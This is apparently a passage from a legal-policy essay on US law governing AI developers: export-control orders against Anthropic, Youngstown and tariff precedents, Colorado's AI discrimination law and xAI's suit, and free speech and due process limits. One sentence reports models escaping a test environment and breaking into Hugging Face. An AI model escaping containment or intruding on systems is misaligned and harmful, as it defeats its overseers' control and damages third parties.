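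Courts can be willing to examine a security measure when the usual review is available. In February and March 2026 the administration labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from dealing with it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California examined the government's reasons in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and wrote that "The record is slim." She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*) and ruled that the government had punished the company for its criticism.

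A month later, in a separate and narrower case, a divided appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to keep Anthropic's models out of its own supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The two rulings can be reconciled because the government has more freedom when it decides what to buy for itself. Neither concerned a ban on sales to the public. Lin's ruling came almost six months after the measures it condemned. An order like the one of June 12 would have been over for weeks by then.

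### Control by agreement

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the arrangement leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part. Trump cited no statute that would let him require participation. Without such a statute, the courts would have quickly blocked a mandatory system, according to another article in Just Security.

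On June 26, two weeks after Lutnick's letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the public that it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch in early July. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, at least under the June 2 order, but the government had just shut down the best products of OpenAI's main competitor.

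In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing without authority from Congress. Conner, a critic of the administration, allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done something similar. He objects mainly to the secrecy. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether a developer that signs up may still share its models with foreign governments.

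A broader agreement followed on September 29, when companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Unlike the audits in the FRONTIER Act, these audits are voluntary, so a company can presumably stop them at any time, though it would have to consider how the administration might react.

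An agreement avoids most of the constitutional questions, since the government needs no enumerated power to make a request of a company, but it also lacks most of the protections of a formal order. When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, there was no order for a judge to review, no written finding and no deadline. This objection to agreements is strongest when the government could impose a harsher measure on a company that refuses. Whether it could do so lawfully depends on how far a president's powers go without a new statute.

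### The steel mills and the tariffs

The basic rule on presidential orders controlling private industry comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, to protect national security by preventing a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could not. Justice Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". He found it in neither, so Truman could not seize the mills without Congress, whatever the war power allowed Congress to do.

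When *Youngstown* arose, the Defense Production Act included a procedure for taking property. The government had not used it, and told the Court that the procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Officials who want to act quickly against an AI model may feel the same way about public notice and interagency review, but *Youngstown* suggests that a court might not accept inconvenience as a reason to skip them.

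Justice Jackson, who had warned about the war power four years earlier, wrote a separate opinion that later courts have treated as the standard guide to presidential power. In his account, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against Congress's will. Truman's action fell in the last category because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes.

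Biden's reporting order and Lutnick's letter each relied on a statute, so both belong in the first group if the statutes authorized them. If remote use of a model is an export, Lutnick had about as much power as the executive branch can have. Otherwise, the department would have to rely on the president's own constitutional powers to regulate a company's sales, which is roughly what Truman tried.

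Judges are also more cautious when an agency claims a very large power under an old law. Under the major questions doctrine, they look for "clear congressional authorization" before reading a statute to give the executive branch a power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that, because of this doctrine and other rules of administrative law, an agency would need a new statute from Congress to require approval for AI models.

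The Supreme Court's latest ruling on the subject, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, came on February 20, 2026, less than four months before Lutnick's letter. Trump had imposed sweeping tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents economic powers against "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threats once they declare an emergency. The Court held 6–3 that those powers do not include imposing tariffs, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report, Volume 33, Issue 7* (2026). The act lets a president "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs.

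The justices wrote seven opinions, and Hunton's *Major Questions Remain About the Major Questions Doctrine* describes them as splintered over what the doctrine means and even whether it exists. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The case therefore shows that a declared emergency will not persuade most of the Court to add a missing power to a statute, but it does not establish that the doctrine applies to every security measure.

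Legion had a better argument than the major questions doctrine, the simpler one about what "release" and "export" mean. The comparison with the tariffs is imperfect, because the 2018 act plainly authorizes export controls and the emergency powers act never mentions tariffs. A judge could also doubt that one temporary letter about two products is a major question, even though they had so many users. The doctrine would be a much greater obstacle if the department tried to turn such letters into a permanent licensing system for every frontier model, since Congress would hardly have hidden such a broad power in rules about sending technology abroad.

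The administration could also have tried to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act against Fable. According to the Harvard Law Review, the act would have been an even weaker legal basis than export law, mainly because it protects informational materials. The tariff ruling does not strengthen the case for using it.

### Compared with a commerce statute

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are the closest comparison, since they would let the same department stop the same kind of model.

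| | Export order of June 2026 | Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Exports and foreign persons' access; in practice, every customer | Development, deployment and internal use, whatever the user's nationality |
| Speed | Took effect on the day Anthropic received it | Immediate if the danger is too imminent for notice |
| Court review | None under the Administrative Procedure Act; constitutional claims and claims that the agency exceeded its powers remain | Federal trial court in Washington for final orders; some constitutional claims earlier |
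| Duration | "Until further notice"; 18 days in the event | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days with new findings |

The table suggests that the security route's reputed speed comes from having a statute ready. Biden's reporting order also rested on a security law, but after almost fifteen months the department had still not finished the rule to carry it out. A commerce statute with an emergency clause could work as quickly as Lutnick's letter did.

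Export law is weakest in its reach. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A company can cause that sort of harm with American staff and servers and no foreign customers, and it is hard to see how requiring an export license would prevent it. The Ohio drug company that keeps a model for its own scientists would have to worry about export rules only if some of those scientists were foreign. A nonprofit that posts its weights online might also be exempt, because the export regulations exclude software that its owner has widely disseminated. According to the Harvard Law Review, even Anthropic had a plausible claim to this exemption, and published weights fit it better than a paid service does.

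For developers, the export order was worse in almost every other way. It required no public finding and had no expiry date. Both before the letter arrived and while complying with it, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but it wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein, who is not a party to the dispute, also concluded that Congress would have to write the standards if the federal government wanted to switch models on and off.

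Security measures that depend on the president's judgment can also end overnight, as Biden's reporting duty did. A statute is more durable, but an administration can make it largely ineffective by exempting nearly everyone it covers, as happened with the Corporate Transparency Act. A new statute also might not stop officials from using older ones. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the exclusive means of restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but a future commerce secretary could describe the danger as foreign espionage and send another letter like Lutnick's.

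## Colorado's AI law and the federal equal-protection suit

On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department asked to join a lawsuit against Colorado's attorney general, arguing that a state law on discrimination by AI violated the Equal Protection Clause. xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, had filed the suit two weeks earlier. Because the defendant was a state official, the department avoided the problem that defeated the Civil Rights Act of 1875, which was that the Fourteenth Amendment restricts states rather than private parties. But the department was using the clause to stop a state from regulating AI developers, not to regulate them itself.

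### What the law required

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024, though he worried publicly about its effect on the industry. The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as models that screen mortgage applications. A system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or was a substantial factor in one. These decisions concerned education, jobs, loans, health care, housing, insurance, legal services and essential government services. According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the definition was broad enough to cover an AI-generated spreadsheet of job applicants' schools and grades.

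Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". They had to tell their business customers about those risks and their efforts to reduce them, and publish a summary. A developer that learned its system had probably caused such discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The businesses that used the systems, called deployers, had to take similar care to protect consumers and tell them when AI was involved in a decision. They also had to assess the impact of their systems every year, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains. Each violation could cost $20,000.

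Most of the dispute was about the definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covered any use of AI that "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" on people because of race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. "Impact" refers to disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone alike harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition exempted systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

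The legislature postponed the law until June 30, 2026, while state officials looked for a compromise. Attorney General Philip Weiser, who would have had to enforce it, called it "really problematic".

### How the federal government joined the case

xAI's complaint had six counts. Two concerned free speech, two concerned interstate commerce, and the others argued that the law was too vague and that it denied equal protection. The Justice Department (2026) took up only the last.

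The Justice Department can intervene in such a case under Title IX of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (not the better-known Title IX of 1972, on sex discrimination in education). The 1964 provision lets the attorney general join a federal lawsuit in which someone claims a denial of equal protection because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, after certifying that the case is of general public importance. The United States can then win the same relief as if it had brought the suit. The provision does not cover claims about free speech or commerce, which may be why the department left them out.

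Congress wrote the provision when Black plaintiffs were suing Southern officials over segregation. In Colorado, the department used it to support a company's challenge to an antidiscrimination law.

### The department's argument

*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Justice Department accused Colorado of both compelling and authorizing discrimination.

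The argument about compulsion began with the fact that a developer could be liable for unequal results that nobody intended. To avoid liability, the developer would have to compare its model's results by race and sex, then change the model to narrow the gaps. The department regarded this change as discrimination because it would alter some people's results on account of their race or sex. The department held the state responsible for the change because state law required it, much as the segregation ordinance in *Peterson v. Greenville* had made a city responsible for a lunch counter's policy.

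A state that treats people differently by race must satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and means narrowly tailored to it. (Courts apply a somewhat easier test to distinctions by sex.) xAI argued that Colorado could not satisfy strict scrutiny because its legislature had made no findings that AI systems were discriminating against anyone.

The department argued that the law's diversity exception authorized intentional discrimination. Under that exception, the law did not count a result as algorithmic discrimination if a company had designed the system to favor certain groups in the name of diversity.

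The first of these arguments goes well beyond AI. Federal employment law has forbidden unjustified disparate impact for decades, so a broad win for the department would have put that law in doubt too. The Supreme Court has not decided whether laws against disparate impact are consistent with equal protection. Justice Scalia wrote in a separate opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the Court would someday have to decide the question. In that case, the Court held that New Haven had violated federal employment law by throwing out a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates did well enough.

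### Was Colorado requiring discrimination?

The department was too quick to equate changing a model with treating people differently by race. Suppose a lender tests two models that predict defaults equally well, and one rejects far more Black applicants because it weighs postal codes. The lender has to look at race to discover this. But if it then picks the other model, that model applies the same criteria to every applicant and does not use race as an input.

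xAI's own example of a method for reducing bias is similar. A developer whose training data includes the sentence "he worked as an engineer" adds a matching sentence about a woman. This may or may not improve the model, but it does not give any particular woman a higher score.

The Supreme Court accepted a version of this distinction in 2015, when it allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that remedies should focus on ending the offending practice by race-neutral means, and warned that racial quotas would raise serious constitutional questions. Colorado could also point out that its law forbade unlawful differential treatment as well as impact, so a developer that added points to every Black applicant's score would have risked breaking it.

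The department's argument is stronger when the most accurate model produces unequal results and no neutral change would reduce the inequality. A developer might then adjust scores by race to avoid a penalty of $20,000 per violation. That danger is real, but it depends on how the attorney general interprets "reasonable care", and he had not yet written any rules, so it is a weak reason to strike down the whole law in advance.

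The diversity exception was harder to defend. Expanding a pool of applicants differs from choosing among them, and a university could expand its pool without considering race by recruiting in towns it had ignored. But the exception was not limited to race-neutral methods. Since the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's admissions policy in 2023, a state would have great difficulty justifying racial preferences for the sake of diversity.

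Colorado could answer that it had only declined to punish certain private choices, and that federal law still applied to them. Courts do not usually treat a state's failure to forbid something as state action. The department could cite *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), which concerned a voter-approved amendment to California's constitution protecting owners who refused to sell or rent to people because of race. The Supreme Court held that the amendment encouraged discrimination and so involved the state in it. Colorado's exception was much narrower, but it too was an express protection. Even if the department won, a court could have struck down only the exception and kept the rest of the law, which would have given developers more duties.

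### Colorado replaces the law

The court did not have to decide any of this in the spring. On April 24, the department moved to intervene and joined xAI and Weiser in asking for a pause. Weiser promised not to enforce the law, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules, according to the joint motion quoted by StateScoop (2026). Three days later, a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties for alleged violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

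On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It drops the developer's duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and focuses on disclosure. From January 1, 2027, developers must tell deployers what a decision-making system is for, what kinds of data trained it and when they should not use it. Deployers must disclose to people that such a system is in use. If the system contributes to a bad outcome, such as a rejected job application, the deployer has 30 days to explain its role. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

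The new law also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. xAI might therefore avoid some duties by changing Grok's terms, though it would also have to stop selling Grok for such decisions. The law retains some protection against discrimination, since it voids contracts in which a company tries to shift liability for its own discriminatory use of covered systems to somebody else (Holland & Knight, 2026).

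xAI's lawsuit survived the repeal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) described it as still pending in May and able to delay the new law. The Colorado Attorney General’s Office (2026) filed proposed rules on August 11, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a public hearing for October 26. Under the April agreement, xAI is to seek its injunction after the rules are finished.

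A court may never rule on the equal protection claim. The new law drops much of what the department objected to, so a court could dismiss the claim as moot unless the department finds a similar defect in the new law. xAI's objections to compelled disclosures and to regulation outside Colorado are more likely to survive, because the new law still requires disclosures from companies based elsewhere.

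### What a federal victory would have changed

If the department had won, the judge would have ordered Weiser not to enforce all or part of the Colorado law. Courts can enforce Section 1 of the Fourteenth Amendment without help from Congress, but the section does not create a regulator, so no federal official would have gained the power to inspect a model, demand a report or stop a release.

Congress could legislate under Section 5 to stop states from discriminating through AI. Such a law might cover a state university that uses a biased model to admit students, but it would not cover a private developer's safety testing, for the same reason that the 1875 act could not cover Murray Stanley's inn. Defeating Colorado's law would only have left xAI with fewer rules to follow.

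### Could a developer be a state actor?

The Fourteenth Amendment would apply directly to a developer if courts treated the company as part of a state government. The leading recent case is *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run the public access channels on Manhattan's cable system. The nonprofit suspended two producers from using its services after they made a film criticizing it, and they sued, claiming it had violated their free speech rights. The Supreme Court ruled against the producers, five to four.

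Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a private party can be a state actor in a few circumstances: when it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, when the government compels it to take a particular action, or when the government acts jointly with it. Running elections is an exclusive public function, but supplying electricity is not. Training AI models would not qualify as one either, because governments have never been the only ones to do it.

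Kavanaugh also wrote that a government license or contract does not make a company a state actor unless the company performs an exclusive public function. That weakens the approach of Senators Dodd and Cooper, who wanted to treat state-licensed businesses as state actors in 1963. Even if a state licensed every frontier developer, the license alone would not make them subject to the Fourteenth Amendment.

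Large contracts alone do not change this. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Court held that a private school was not a state actor when it fired teachers, even though almost all its money came from public sources. But in *West v. Atkins* (1988), it held that a private doctor was a state actor when he treated prisoners under a contract with North Carolina. The state had a constitutional duty to provide medical care, and the prisoners could not go to anyone else.

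A developer that sells a model to a county welfare office is usually more like the school. It would begin to resemble the doctor if its own employees set the cutoff for benefits and the county applied the results without checking them. A court might then let a family sue the developer as well as the county. But the company would be a state actor only for its work on benefits, not when it trained its next model or sold access to a bank.

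Federal contracts are even less useful as a basis for legislation under Section 5. A company that works closely with the Pentagon might in rare cases count as a federal actor, but the equal protection rule for the federal government comes from the Fifth Amendment, which Section 5 does not give Congress the power to enforce.

Compulsion was closest to the department's theory in Colorado. If a state forced a developer to favor applicants by race, courts could hold the state responsible. The usual remedy would be to stop the state from forcing the developer to do so, which again would give Congress no general power over the developer.

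### The December order and the pork case

The administration also had a Commerce Clause argument available. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump accused Colorado's law of forcing AI models to "produce false results". The law firm Proskauer links this order to the Justice Department's decision to intervene. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, including for violating the Commerce Clause. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify onerous state AI laws by March 11, 2026, but Cooper and colleagues found that no list had appeared by late April.

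The order relied on the Dormant Commerce Clause, a court-made rule that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not legislated. The Supreme Court used this reasoning against Louisiana's steamboat law in *Hall v. DeCuir* and Virginia's bus segregation law in *Morgan v. Virginia*. Trump complained in the order that state AI laws sometimes regulate conduct beyond state borders. Cooper and colleagues point out that xAI mentioned interstate effects in its Colorado complaint, but the department did not.

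The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes this argument harder to win. The Court upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa or North Carolina would have to change their barns or lose a large market. In an opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch, the Court rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if in practice it controls business elsewhere.

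xAI tried to distinguish *Ross* with a hypothetical case. A hospital outside Colorado buys access to Grok from xAI in California and uses it to make a medical decision about a visitor from Colorado. Under the 2024 law, xAI argued, the patient's residence would be enough to make xAI liable, even though nothing happened in Colorado. A footnote in *Ross* left room for this objection by distinguishing laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere "by those with no connection to the State".

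The hospital example is a good objection to applying the law in that situation, but it does little to justify voiding the law for a Denver bank that uses Grok on its own customers. xAI also has users and business customers in Colorado, so it cannot easily claim to have no connection to the state.

xAI also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The company predicted that it would have to alter Grok nationwide, perhaps by retraining it, to prevent discrimination that other laws already forbid. It noted that none of the major developers has its headquarters in Colorado. But California's pork law also fell mostly on producers elsewhere, and it survived. The justices in *Ross* could not agree on how to apply *Pike*, although most of them kept the test. A judge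 who used it here would have to compare a developer's engineering costs with a tenant's interest in not losing an apartment because of race, and it is hard to see what the common unit would be.

Even a successful Dormant Commerce Clause suit would only remove a state law. Trump's order could not remove one by itself, and Congress had not passed any of the bills to displace state AI rules. To show that fifty sets of rules would burden a national AI market, the administration has to show that such a market exists, which is also the best evidence that Congress can regulate AI.

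### The AI Civil Rights Act

Some members of Congress want a national law with aims similar to Colorado's. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in 2024, and he and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York reintroduced it in late 2025. It would bar developers and deployers from offering or using algorithms that discriminate or have an unjustified disparate impact in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and credit. It would also require independent audits before and after companies deploy such systems. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and injured individuals could all enforce it.

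Despite the bill's name, its natural basis is the commerce power. Most of the companies are private, and hiring, lending and renting are economic activities. Congress could defend the bill much as it defended Title II, and could more easily show a link to interstate trade than it did with Ollie's Barbecue.

The enforcement power would be a poor basis for a disparate impact rule even for government agencies. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had failed a written test at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Supreme Court held that unequal results do not violate equal protection without a discriminatory purpose. A disparate impact rule for state agencies would therefore go further than the Constitution does, and under *Boerne* Congress would have to show that the rule was a proportionate response to actual violations. But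 Congress can use Section 5 to let people sue states for money without the states' consent, which it generally cannot do under the commerce power.

The Justice Department's argument against Colorado would also apply to this bill. If preventing disparate impact forces companies to discriminate by race, a federal law requiring them to prevent it would violate the Fifth Amendment, even if the law fell within Congress's commerce power.

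### Free speech and the licensing of models

Developers could raise free speech claims like xAI's against federal regulation too, whichever power Congress used.

xAI described its decisions about training Grok as editorial choices, like those of a video game designer or a social media company. It said that Colorado was forcing it to replace Grok's answers with the state's views about fairness, and that users had a right to the original answers. This is a plausible objection to a law that tells a chatbot what to say about history or politics. It is weaker when Grok ranks mortgage applicants. As the Supreme Court explained in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can make an employer take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without becoming a regulation of speech.

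The claim about disclosures is more serious. Courts usually allow the government to require factual and uncontroversial information in commercial advertising, such as a lawyer's fees. xAI argued that its reports would not be advertising, and that describing its risks of algorithmic discrimination would mean adopting Colorado's contested definition. A federal rule that made developers report the theft of a model's weights would be easier to defend because the report would be factual. A published estimate of catastrophic risk would involve more opinion, though companies routinely make predictions in securities filings.

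xAI has raised free speech objections elsewhere with little success so far. A federal judge refused to block a California law on disclosing training data, and xAI's appeal was pending in April. In Minnesota, the company challenged a ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people. It waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and asked for an emergency order three days before it took effect. The judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because of that delay, and xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026).

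A federal licensing system would raise a further problem if courts treated the release of a model as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's requirement that a state board approve films before theaters could show them. The Court held that a censor must act quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt court decision. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could last 45 days before a developer could argue in court that its model was safe. That delay might be too long for published weights that count as speech, but *Freedman* would not protect a model that was breaking into hospital computers.

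Due process would limit the government even when no speech is involved. A company that holds a license generally has a right to notice and a fair hearing before the government revokes it. To decide how much procedure is necessary, courts consider what the company stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, and how much extra steps would burden the government. In an emergency, the government can hold the hearing afterward. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors shut down dangerous strip mines at once, partly because a mine operator who asked for temporary relief would get an answer within five days. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce 30 days to hold a hearing and decide, and a developer losing millions of dollars a day could reasonably consider that slow.

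The Constitution also requires a regulator's rules to be clear enough to follow. xAI complained that Colorado had not defined "reasonable care" or "historical discrimination". The complaint about "reasonable care" is weak, since courts have applied such standards in accident cases for centuries. The complaint about "historical discrimination" is stronger, because a developer could not easily tell how far back to look or which groups to include. Congress can reduce the risk of vagueness by writing measurable thresholds, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors did for catastrophic risk.
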